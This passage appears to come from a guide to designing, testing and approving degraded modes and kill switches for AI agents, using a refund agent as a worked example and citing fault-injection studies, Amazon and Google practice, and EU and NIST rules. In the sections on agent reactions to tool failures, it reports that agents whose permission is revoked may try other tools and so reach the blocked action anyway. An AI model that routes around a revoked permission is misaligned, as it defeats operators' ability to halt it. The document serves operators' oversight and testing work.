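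**A tested second provider.** A second model from the same developer helps when the developer withdraws one model, but it may not help if an order or dispute covers the whole company. A model from another provider needs the separate tests described for chatbots. The customer can also download a model and run its own copy. The developer can't switch off that copy, and O'Brien and colleagues consider restrictions on such models largely unenforceable, but the customer has to find and fix the model's faults without the developer's help.

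The customer's software also has to distinguish between these events, because they call for different responses:

| What the software receives | What has probably happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A success code with the stop reason "refusal" | A classifier declined this request | Retry only on a fallback the developer permits, or show fixed text |
| An answer that names a different model | The fallback answered | Record it, and check whether the task needs the stronger model |
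| An error with the code "cyber_policy" | OpenAI has revoked access over suspicious activity | Find the user responsible, and move other users to the tested substitute |
| Errors on every request | An outage or a withdrawal | Switch to the tested substitute |

The first row is an exception to the rule that failover should exclude requests a filter has refused. Anthropic chooses the permitted fallbacks for each type of risk, and they may be less capable models that can do less harm with the same request. The rule still applies to models from other companies.

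## Testing a degraded mode

Some experienced engineers believe that a fallback often does more harm than good. Jacob Gabrielson's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, which he says grew out of a 2006 internal document at Amazon, explains why the company almost never uses one. By "fallback" he means a different mechanism for achieving the same result, which includes a substitute model or a paper form but not switching a function off.

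### The case against fallbacks

Around 2001, Amazon's retail website began showing how quickly each product could ship. The database holding this information couldn't keep up with the queries, so engineers added a cache, a program on each web server that stored answers. If a cache failed, its server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database at once, and it locked up. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses worldwide also stopped because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds.

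Such cases lead Amazon to object to fallbacks more generally, partly because engineers struggle to reproduce the conditions in which they run, such as an overload across many machines. A fallback can also fail, and it adds strain to a system already in trouble. A bug in it may stay hidden for years, long enough for the people who wrote the code to forget how it works.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the book *Site Reliability Engineering*, likewise warns that code nobody uses often doesn't work, and that a complicated degraded mode may switch on when nobody wants it. Google also describes a YouTube outage that staff tried to end with a risky way of shedding load, which set off a cascading failure.

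*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) provides more systematic evidence of how common the problem is than two companies' anecdotes. It covers 198 randomly sampled failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they cut off all or most users. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the other failures.

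Many of the mistakes were basic. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code logged the error and did nothing else, shut everything down over a minor problem, or contained a programmer's note to finish it later. One unfinished handler took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, the code was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the fault.

The sample contains only reported failures and leaves out errors that the software handled correctly, so the 92% doesn't show how often error handling fails. The systems were databases and similar software, not AI workloads. Still, the study supports Amazon's claim that rarely used code is dangerous. It weakens Amazon's claim that such code is hard to test, because simple tests would have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures, and three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of all the failures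 in the sample.

### Making a fallback less risky

Amazon recommends regularly using any fallback that a system can't do without. In its preferred design, a service runs both the main mechanism and the fallback all the time and chooses between their answers at random. Similarly, a company could have staff process 5% of refunds every day. If their payment permission expired, the company would find out within a day.

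However, regular use on a small scale doesn't test capacity. Amazon's database could presumably have answered a few servers whose caches had failed, and it broke down only when all the servers queried it at once. Random choice also requires both answers to be good enough for customers. A shop wouldn't send random customers to a static FAQ when its chatbot could have found their orders.

**A degraded mode should be simpler than the main path.** A simple fallback is easier to check, and a page of checked text has fewer parts that can break than a second chatbot. Google also advises keeping degraded modes simple because staff have little experience of running them. But simplicity doesn't give a fallback more capacity, and the one behind the 2001 outage was only a few lines of code.

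Removing capabilities is better than adding a second path because it leaves less new code to go wrong. A read-only agent, for example, runs the same software as before with fewer permissions. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accepts modes of this kind. Its *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* suggests that when the main database is unavailable, a service can read from copies and queue customers' changes until the database returns. The queue suits an outage, but after an agent has malfunctioned, it may be full of wrong changes.

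Removing a capability is the safest of these approaches for most agents, but it still needs testing. The agent may respond badly to the missing function, and people or other systems have to handle the work it no longer does.

### Where the objection fails

Amazon is concerned with failures that prevent a service from producing a useful result. More reliable components and extra copies are good alternatives to a fallback for those failures. If each of two servers is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time.

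The same calculation doesn't work for a model that is running but harmful. If a refund agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, two copies sharing the work will also get 5% wrong. Retrying doesn't help either, because a wrong refund looks like a success and doesn't trigger a retry. Using a different model doesn't help if both models read the same faulty documents.

If an agent is paying the wrong people, the operator needs a way to take away its power to pay, however reliable the servers are. Amazon questions switching to a worse mechanism when something is already going wrong, but here the better mechanism is causing the harm. Amazon's warning about untested modes still applies to this switch, because if the revocation fails, the agent keeps paying while staff believe they have stopped it.

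### How agents react when their tools fail

After an operator revokes a permission, every call that needs it returns an error until somebody restores the permission. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* tested agents under similar conditions, using a program that sat between each agent and its tools and could return errors, delay the tools' answers or change their content. The paper chose a realistic mix of faults by classifying 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source tool projects. About 91% of the faults in that mix were permanent, and 71% were explicit error messages.

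The agents ran on two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B, in three software frameworks. Each combination of model and framework attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions, one with injected faults and two without, for a total of 1,350 runs.

Faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet between 88% and 97% of the runs with faults still finished, depending on the model and framework, so an operator who checked only whether runs finished would have missed most of the damage. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one did, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage.

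The study concludes that agents treat all failures as potentially temporary. This conclusion is based on samples of the larger model's written reasoning, in which the model typically guessed that it had used the wrong format and never worked out that a fault was permanent. The agents' behavior was more mixed. After the 1,302 failed calls, agents tried a different tool 57% of the time, stopped calling tools 22% of the time, and called the same tool again 21% of the time. In 38 runs, the agent called a failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest series was 12 retries.

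An operator should therefore test for both reactions. Repeated calls add load, while an agent that tries a different tool may find another way to do what the operator has just blocked. (The fault mix comes from problems that people reported publicly, which tend to be the persistent ones, so the scores don't predict performance in ordinary use.)

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared how AI agents respond when a tool returns an error and when it returns a plausible wrong value. Six models carried out 24 tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading, across 1,920 runs. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error, but in only 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of comparable runs in which the call had succeeded. Telling agents to check every result made no measurable difference, though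 Kraishan tried this on only one pair of models.

Agents did worst when a tool was removed. They reached the same final state as in a fault-free run 39.9% of the time, whereas two fault-free runs of the same task matched 63.3% of the time. Kraishan counts reaching that state as recovery, which makes sense if the tool failed by accident. In a drill, the same result can mean that the restriction failed, for example if the operator has removed the payment tool and the agent still gets the refund paid.

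*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a practical way to test a repair. The software records the responses of an agent's real tools, reruns the agent with one response altered, and then repeats the same fault after the developer makes a change. It covers 12 types of fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. When agents failed, they usually used wrong information confidently instead of crashing.

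A fault-injection test can also pass without testing anything. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, 55 of the 450 runs meant to contain faults had none, often because the agent never called a tool. In Kraishan's study, the fault never took effect in 226 of 1,536 runs. *SSCBench* (2026) adds that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though only one agent had access to information that contradicted the false value. Testers should therefore check the logs to confirm that the fault occurred and to see what information the agent received afterwards.

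### Five tests, from one switch to a night drill

The following sequence starts with tests that can't hurt customers and becomes more realistic at each stage. The example is a refund agent whose target state is read-only, with refund requests going to staff. It receives 200 requests an hour, 80 of them for refunds. The figures in this example are invented.

Engineers test each switch separately by revoking one permission, trying to use it from the agent's own account, and then restoring it. For the payment permission, they can try to send one cent to an account the company owns. They repeat this for every permission and every route to the same function. Revoking everything together could hide a broken switch. For example, blocking the network connection would make a payment fail even if the payment permission were still in place.

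**Fault injection in staging.** In a test copy of the system that holds no live credentials, engineers cause the kinds of failure the mode is supposed to handle. They should inject plausible wrong values as well as errors. They should also let the real monitors raise the alarm, because staging is the safest place to measure detection time.

If testers inject faults at random, long tasks need particular attention because they are more likely to encounter at least one. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives each step that uses a tool a fixed probability of a fault. At 10% a step, the chance of at least one fault is 19% for a task with two such steps and 65% for a task with ten. The study also uses the same random seeds for every method it compares, so that no method gets an easier set of faults. Where several agents work together,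 testers can also disrupt the messages between them. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies such disruptions.

A test of the fallback should reproduce the busiest hour, with all the traffic arriving at once, as it would after a real switch. Google recommends increasing the load until something breaks, both gradually and suddenly, because the two can give different results. The test must include retries, because if three layers of software each make up to four attempts, one customer's click can produce 4³ = 64 attempts on an already overloaded database. When people are the fallback, the company can have them process an hour of recorded requests on a copy of the system.

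Testers should then reduce the load and see whether the system recovers. In Google's example, a service that works at 10,000 requests a second starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 probably won't stop the crashes, because only a few servers are still healthy. If a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

**The company should hold a drill in production with a small share of traffic.** Live customers phrase requests in ways that testers don't expect, and live accounts have permissions that the test copy may lack. Sending 5% of requests to the degraded mode for two hours would delay about eight refunds. Google advises keeping spare capacity in case the automatic protections fail. The company should also agree beforehand on what would end the drill early.

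The agent's permissions complicate such a drill. If all requests go through one account, revoking that account's payment permission stops every refund. The company therefore needs a second copy of the agent with its own account for the 5%, which means the drill tests that account instead of the main one.

**The company should repeat the drill at night with only the on-call person.** Traffic is low enough at 03:00 to switch the main account and the whole service. An observer can be present to stop the drill if customers suffer, but shouldn't help. The night drill can reveal delays that daytime tests miss. For example, a switch that took four minutes in the afternoon might take 35 at night because the payment system requires confirmation from a second administrator, who is asleep.

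The on-call person should also manage without any tool the incident might disable. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a 2017 incident that logged 350 million users out of their devices and services. Google's teams had expected to coordinate their response through the company's own chat and video services. Google now advises having independent backup channels and testing them.

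### What counts as a pass

The operator should write down the pass criteria before the first test, because staff who have just spent a night on a drill will be tempted to accept a result that narrowly fails. Suppose a wrong refund becomes hard to recover after 20 minutes, so the time to safe state must be shorter than that. In staging, the monitors take up to eight minutes to detect the fault. The production tests should not make the live agent pay wrong refunds, so they begin with a simulated alarm and allow the remaining 12 minutes to reach the safe state.

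| Test | Time limit | Order questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Each switch alone | 5 minutes for the switch | A sample question |
| Faults in staging | 20 minutes from the fault | 95% of the test set |
| Full load | 20 minutes from the fault | 95% at the busiest hour's rate |
| 5% of live traffic | 12 minutes from the alarm | 95% |
| Night, on-call person alone | 12 minutes from the alarm | 95% |

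The other criteria are the same in every test:

- **Forbidden actions that succeed: zero.** Testers have to attempt each forbidden action by every known route. If nobody tried to make a payment, the absence of payments proves nothing.
- **In-flight work: all accounted for.** Every refund that the agent had started must end up as paid, cancelled or assigned to a named member of staff. When engineers check the switches, they can start one test refund beforehand and follow it.
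- **Logs: complete.** Somebody who wasn't present should be able to reconstruct what the agent did, who switched the mode and when.
- **Return: clean.** The agent gets back exactly the permissions it had before, and each waiting refund is paid once. The temporary accounts are gone, and the monitors are on.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, shows why preventing duplicate payments isn't enough to account for in-flight work. Xu built software that carries out an agent's actions, then interrupted it in controlled ways, for example by crashing it just after an action took effect. In 200 runs with crashes or repeated requests, simpler versions of the software repeated the action in 117, while the full version repeated it in none.

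Xu then switched off reconciliation, the step in which the software checks with the other system whether the action went through. The software still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, it could no longer determine whether the action had happened. With a refund agent, staff would be unable to tell 100 customers whether their money was on its way, yet the system would still pass a drill that counted only double payments.

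Complete logging also has drawbacks. Xu's full version does not mark an action as finished until it has saved the evidence, so when Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. The operator has to decide beforehand whether the agent may continue without a working log. The full version also handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, which is a good reason to leave all logging on during the load test.

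By comparison, blocking unauthorised actions took no extra time. The simplest version carried out all 100 actions that lacked valid authorisation, while a version that checked authorisation first carried out none. These results come from one researcher's own software, tested on 24 constructed cases, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. They are a good guide to what a drill should check, but not to how often such problems occur in live systems.

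When a test fails, the team should fix the problem and rerun every test that the fix could affect. It should then send the results to whoever approves the mode.

### How much a clean drill proves

A degraded mode can pass several drills in a row and still be unreliable. If it fails with probability *p* each time staff switch it on, and the drills are independent, the probability that *n* drills all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A mode that fails one time in five therefore has a 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% chance of passing ten drills in a row.

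To rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence, the operator needs enough clean drills that a mode with that rate would have passed them all at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

| Clean drills in a row | Failure rates they rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% |
| 5 | Above 45% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 20 | Above 14% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |

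Ten drills without a failure therefore can't rule out that the mode fails a quarter of the time. If the operator planned to allow one failure in the series, it would need 93 drills instead of 59 to rule out a 5% failure rate.

Real drills are also rarely independent. If the same engineer runs the same script 59 times in an afternoon, the results show that the script works for that engineer that afternoon, but they are weak evidence that it will work for a colleague at night or with next month's configuration. At one drill a month, 59 drills take almost five years, and the model, the permissions and the staff will all have changed by then. Drills run before a significant change count for less, because they tested a different system.

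An operator can learn more from the same effort by testing the automatic and human parts separately. Software can revoke a test account's permissions every night, try a forbidden payment and restore the permissions. After 299 clean nights, or about ten months, a failure rate above 1% is unlikely for the automatic part. If staff also complete ten clean drills, the human part could still fail up to 26% of the time. The combined failure rate is then at most about 27%, with at least 90% confidence because both limits have to hold. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human steps, so removing one of them, such as the second administrator's confirmation, may improve the mode more than another year of nightly tests.

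## Approving a degraded mode: triggers, authority, exit and legal duties

Somebody has to read the test results and decide whether the company can rely on the degraded mode. The written decision should fit on one page, because the on-call engineer needs it during an incident and an auditor needs it afterwards. The completed record below is for the refund agent in the earlier examples, with invented details.

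| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target state | Read-only. The agent answers questions about orders but can't pay refunds. Refund requests join a queue for staff. |
| Trigger | Automatic: two full refunds for one order. Human: a chance of more than 15% that the agent has a serious fault. |
| Who may switch it on alone | The on-call engineer, the duty manager or the finance manager |
| Maximum duration | 8 hours, after which the duty manager extends it or orders a full stop |
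| User notice | "We can't pay refunds through this chat at the moment. We have saved your request and will email you by tomorrow evening." |
| Exit conditions | Staff have fixed or isolated the cause, checked 132 drafted refunds in a row without finding an error, and accounted for all in-flight work. The engineering lead and the finance manager both agree. After a proven false alarm, the duty manager can end the mode alone. |
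| Latest drill | 14 October 2026, 03:00, on-call engineer alone. Read-only after 9 minutes (limit 12). Met all pass criteria. |
| Remaining risk | The agent could still show one customer's order to another. The mode has passed only three drills, which rule out failure rates above 63% but not lower ones. |
| Signatories | Product owner, engineering lead, finance manager, head of customer service |
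| Expiry | 14 January 2027, or at once if the agent gets a new tool, a new model or wider permissions |

The eight-hour limit is based on the queue of refund requests. At 80 an hour, 640 would be waiting by then, and staff who approve 60 an hour would need almost 11 hours to clear them, not counting new ones. After eight hours, a person has to decide what happens next. The system shouldn't return to normal by itself, because the fault may still be there and nobody may be watching.

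### Who signs

Each signatory should be responsible for something they can check. The product owner confirms what customers lose in read-only mode, and the engineering lead confirms that the switch works. The finance manager accepts the remaining loss, and the head of customer service confirms that staff can handle the queue. If all four sign the whole page, each may assume that somebody else has looked at the drill.

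The product owner shouldn't be the only one to sign, because an hour in read-only mode shows up immediately in the product's usage figures, while wrong refunds show up later in the finance department's accounts. LeadDev's *Your incident response wasn’t built for AI* (2026), an opinion article for engineering managers, describes a similar split in which the product team chooses the model, the platform team answers the alarms, and neither is responsible for the quality of the output.

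EU rules for algorithmic trading address this conflict of interest. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function to monitor it in real time. If a firm sets up an independent function for this monitoring, its staff must be able to challenge the trader and must not report to them.

### Changes that void the approval

| Change | Why the old approval no longer holds | What to repeat |
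|---|---|---|
| New tool | Read-only mode may leave the tool switched on | The list of capabilities, the test of that tool's switch, the staging tests |
| New model or version | It may react differently when it loses a permission | The staging tests and the order questions |
| Wider permissions | The existing switch may not revoke the new ones | Every switch test, from the agent's own account |

A reworded greeting needs only an entry in the change log. The European Commission's trading rules make a similar distinction. Someone chosen by senior management must review any material change before it goes live, and the depth of the review must match the size of the change. The firm must also record when it made each material software change, what changed, who made the change and who approved it.

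A supplier can force a change on short notice, for example by retiring a model. If the team can't repeat the tests in time, the target state should be a tested full stop until the team has repeated them.

A repair after an incident is often such a change too. If engineers fix the refund agent by giving it a newer model, they void the approval just when people want the agent back. They should repeat the tests before restoring its payment permission.

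### How sure to be before switching

An unneeded hour in read-only mode costs the refund agent's operator $240 more than normal service. If a quarter of the refunds are wrong, the same hour saves $1,360. With *p* as the probability of such a fault, switching pays when

*p* × $1,360 > (1 − *p*) × $240

which gives *p* > 240 ÷ 1,600 = 15%. The on-call engineer can therefore be fairly confident that nothing is wrong and still be right to switch.

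The threshold depends on how bad the fault would be. If *e* is the share of refunds that a fault makes wrong, it does 80 × $80 × *e* = $6,400 × *e* of damage an hour, and switching pays when *p* exceeds $240 ÷ ($6,400 × *e*):

| Share of refunds that are wrong | Switch when the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 75% |
| 25% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |

An engineer who doesn't know the severity can multiply *p* by *e*. Switching is worthwhile once the product is above 3.75%, whichever of the two is uncertain. Staff shouldn't have to do this arithmetic during an incident, so the record gives a single figure, which they can practise judging in drills.

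### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Software can switch the mode within seconds, but it will also switch on every false alarm. Suppose a serious fault that makes a quarter of refunds wrong is present in one hour out of 1,000. A monitor detects 90% of these faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy hours. In 1,000 hours it produces about ten false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so about 8% of its alarms are real.

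That is below the 15% threshold. If each alarm put the agent into read-only mode for an hour, the false ones would cost about $2,400 and the real ones would save about $1,220. The operator would have to halve the false alarms to make automatic switching worthwhile.

Another solution is a milder automatic response. Suppose the software holds refunds when the alarm sounds, and the delay costs $16 an hour in complaints. The hold prevents $1,600 an hour of damage if the fault is real, so it pays once the chance of a fault exceeds 1%. The on-call engineer can then look at the held refunds and either release them or switch the software to read-only. If nobody responds within ten minutes, the software should switch to read-only itself.

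Some signals are reliable enough to trigger a degraded mode without human judgement. For example, two full refunds for one order are almost always a mistake. Under the European Commission's trading rules, a trading system must shut off automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

An attacker who discovers an automatic trigger can set it off. If the refund agent switched to read-only mode whenever refund requests doubled, anyone could disable it by sending enough requests. A trigger that counts payments is harder to abuse because only the agent can make them.

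### Who may switch it on alone

In CoSAI's sample table of responsibilities for AI incidents, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an AI engineer is responsible for doing it. Legal and compliance staff are to be consulted, and communications staff informed.

Consulting a lawyer during an incident is a problem at night. If it takes half an hour to reach one and a quarter of refunds are wrong, the wait costs $680. The consultation may also be unnecessary, because the lawyer can review the degraded mode and its notice before launch. During an incident, someone would then only have to tell the lawyer what has happened. CoSAI expects organisations to adapt the table, and the consultation requirement is a sensible part to change.

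LeadDev proposes a stricter rule, under which a system can launch only if the on-call person can disable the affected capability at three in the morning without releasing new software or waking anybody. A switch that needs a second administrator's confirmation would fail this condition even if it worked perfectly. The article also recommends putting the rule in the launch checklist so that engineers don't have to argue for it again before each release. It offers no data, but the reasoning is sound for an agent that can do damage at night.

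Letting one person use the switch alone saves time, but that person could use it by mistake or out of malice. For the refund agent, an unneeded switch costs $240 an hour, which is acceptable given the time saved. For a fleet of robotaxis, the added speed would not justify the risk, because an unneeded stop can injure somebody. The operator might let one person stop a single car but require two people to stop the fleet.

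The switch can consist of several controls. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a trading firm may combine procedures and switches, provided that one decision is enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. A refund agent that pays through two companies may likewise need two revocations, but the engineer should have to make only one decision.

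Trading rules also give a second party the ability to stop a system. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue to be able to cancel a member's orders at the member's request when the member is technically unable to do so. Similarly, the operator of a refund agent could arrange for its payment company to block the agent's account after a phone call if the operator's own systems are down.

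### Leaving the mode

The agent should stay in read-only mode as long as the chance of a serious fault is above 15%, the same threshold as for entering it. Leaving still takes more evidence than entering. Before an alarm, a fault is unlikely and staff are looking for a reason to suspect one. Once they have confirmed a fault, they need good evidence that it has gone, and they have more time to collect it because the harm has stopped.

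The telescope system described earlier has the opposite rule. Tong and colleagues designed it to leave its normal level after three consecutive failed calls to the language model, each with a five-second limit, and to return after one success. This works in a complete outage, when every call fails until the service is back, but in a partial outage the system may switch back and forth.

Suppose a system makes one call a minute and 80% of calls fail at random. If it enters degraded mode after three failures in a row and returns to normal after one success, each switch takes about five calls on average, so it enters and leaves degraded mode about six times an hour. If it needed three successes in a row to return, it would do so only about once every 2 hours and 40 minutes.

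Repeated switching probably does the telescope little harm, because it changes level without a restart and logs each change. A refund agent would have new unfinished work to resolve each time it switched. One success would also be weak evidence that it had recovered, because an agent that gets a quarter of its refunds wrong will still get the next one right three times out of four.

Staff can collect better evidence by first moving from read-only mode to human approval, in which the agent drafts refunds and people check them. The team has to test this mode too. In the earlier cost comparison, normal service was the cheapest choice when fewer than about 2.5% of refunds were wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of wrong refunds, 132 drafts in a row without a detected error rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.9 × 0.025)¹³² ≈ 0.05. At 60 drafts an hour, this takes just over two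 hours.

The result depends on how carefully the reviewers work. LeadDev rightly recommends measuring how many errors reviewers catch, but it also treats an approval rate above the mid-90s as a sign that they aren't really checking. If an agent gets 98% of refunds right, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. A better test is to plant some incorrect refunds among the drafts and count how many the reviewers reject.

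Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of a repair, with explicit criteria for ending it, because a single test can't verify a system whose output varies. CoSAI advises a gradual return to normal operation, with closer monitoring and leadership approval at key stages.

A slow exit can also discourage people from entering the degraded mode. An engineer who sees a 20% chance that something is wrong should switch, but may hesitate if switching back always takes a day and several signatures. The record therefore includes a shorter exit for false alarms. If staff show that the monitor miscounted, the duty manager can restore normal service without the 132 drafts.

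The plan should also cover what happens if the agent never returns to service, for instance because its supplier has withdrawn the model. A comparable NIST control for computer sites calls for preparing for circumstances that prevent a return to the main site.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest duty, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include certain systems for hiring, credit scoring and border control, but probably not an ordinary refund agent. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state" (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 14* page).

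The article requires a means of stopping the system, but it doesn't define a safe state or mention reduced service or drills. A provider would still have to work out what state the system halts in before it could show that the state is safe.

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but fallbacks are optional. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

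Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI connected with the regulated products in Annex I. A system already in use by the relevant date generally falls under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A new model that voids an internal approval could also bring an older system under the Act if the change counts as significant.

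Investment firms that trade by algorithm already have much more detailed duties. Under the European Commission's trading rules, a firm must:

- be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each one
- have a written policy for using this kill function, and give compliance staff access to it or constant contact with somebody who has access
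- be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading
- have another way to manage the orders and positions that remain
- review and test these arrangements every year, and test its systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months

These rules cover the stop, the in-flight work and the testing, but they don't require a partial service. The kill function covers only orders that haven't gone through. It would have stopped Knight Capital from buying more shares on its outstanding orders, but the firm would still have held the shares it had already bought.

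### What the standards add

NIST's control catalogue is more specific about the target state. US federal agencies must apply the controls selected for their systems, but for most private companies the catalogue is advice unless a contract makes it binding.

CP-12 (Safe Mode) and SC-24 (Fail in Known State), the two controls described at the start, leave the organisation to define the state. The switch into safe mode can be automatic or manual, according to *CP-12 Safe Mode*, a reproduction of CP-12. SI-17 requires the organisation to carry out specified procedures when specified failures occur, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 SI-17*.

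A separate control, CP-4, requires the organisation to test its contingency plan at a frequency it chooses, review the results and correct any problems. As an optional addition, the organisation can deliberately disrupt the system, for example by changing its privileges. This closely resembles a drill in which staff revoke an agent's write access.

UpGuard's *SC-24* places that control in the baseline, the set of controls an agency starts from, for high-impact systems. VMware marked an older version of CP-12 as "P0, so not required" in its compliance documents. An organisation that selects only the controls in its baseline could therefore comply without ever defining a safe mode.

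Manage 2.4 of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. It doesn't call for a defined reduced service. Open Security Architecture links CP-12 to both Manage 2.4 and Article 14(4) of the AI Act, which helps operators find related texts, but the provisions aren't equivalent. A stop button might satisfy Article 14(4)(e), but it wouldn't satisfy CP-12 without a defined set of restrictions.

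NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for particular uses. It renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026 after an executive order. NIST issued a discussion draft for predictive AI in January. Its concept paper also proposed overlays for single agents and groups of agents. These would be the most relevant to a refund agent.

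The 2026 approach book from Japan's AI Safety Institute, described earlier, is also government guidance. It recommends predefined containment measures but does not require them.

| Text | Force | Defined state? | Means of stopping? | Testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Duty for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only "a safe state" | Yes | Not mentioned |
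| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Resilience is a duty from the same dates, fallbacks are optional | No | No | Not mentioned |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Duty for investment firms | A planned shutdown, no partial service | Yes | Every year |
| NIST CP-12 and SC-24 | Duty for US agencies where selected, otherwise advice | Yes | Through the defined state | Under CP-4 |
| NIST SI-17 | Duty for US agencies where selected, otherwise advice | Defined procedures | Only if the procedures include it | Under CP-4 |
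| NIST Manage 2.4 | Advice | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| CoSAI | Advice | Suggests standard fallback modes | Yes | Exercises every quarter |

An operator outside these categories may have no specific duty to define a degraded mode. It can still be liable for the harm its system causes, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's answer.

### A minimum version for small teams

The full procedure isn't worthwhile for every workload. Suppose a shop with five staff has an agent that pays ten $80 refunds a week. If every refund in a week were wrong, the shop would lose $800. Writing the full record, running all the tests and holding regular drills might take 60 hours a year, or $3,000 at $50 an hour. The procedure would pay for itself only if it prevented almost four such weeks a year.

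Microsoft also concedes that teams with immature incident processes may not keep up the discipline that its staged approach demands. A short procedure that staff actually follow is better than a long one they ignore. IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, from an association of privacy professionals, suggests a good place to start, which is to settle who can make the "no-go" decision to pause the system. For the shop, the following would be enough:

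- **A limit:** the payment company rejects any refunds above $300 a day in total.
- **A target state:** the agent is off, and a fixed notice gives customers an email address.
- **A switch:** two named people can each cancel the agent's payment key alone, from their phones.
- **An exit:** both of them agree to turn the agent back on after checking its last 20 refunds.
- **A test:** they cancel a key and try a one-cent payment every three months, and after any new tool, model or permission.

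The owner could write this down in an hour, and each test would take about ten minutes. A full stop is acceptable because staff can easily pay ten refunds a week by hand. The daily limit matters most because it caps the loss at $300 a day even if nobody notices the fault.

How much preparation a workload needs should depend on the possible harm, not the size of the team. A two-person team running a chatbot that advises patients on doses needs the fuller preparation, because a payment limit can't cap the harm from a wrong dose.
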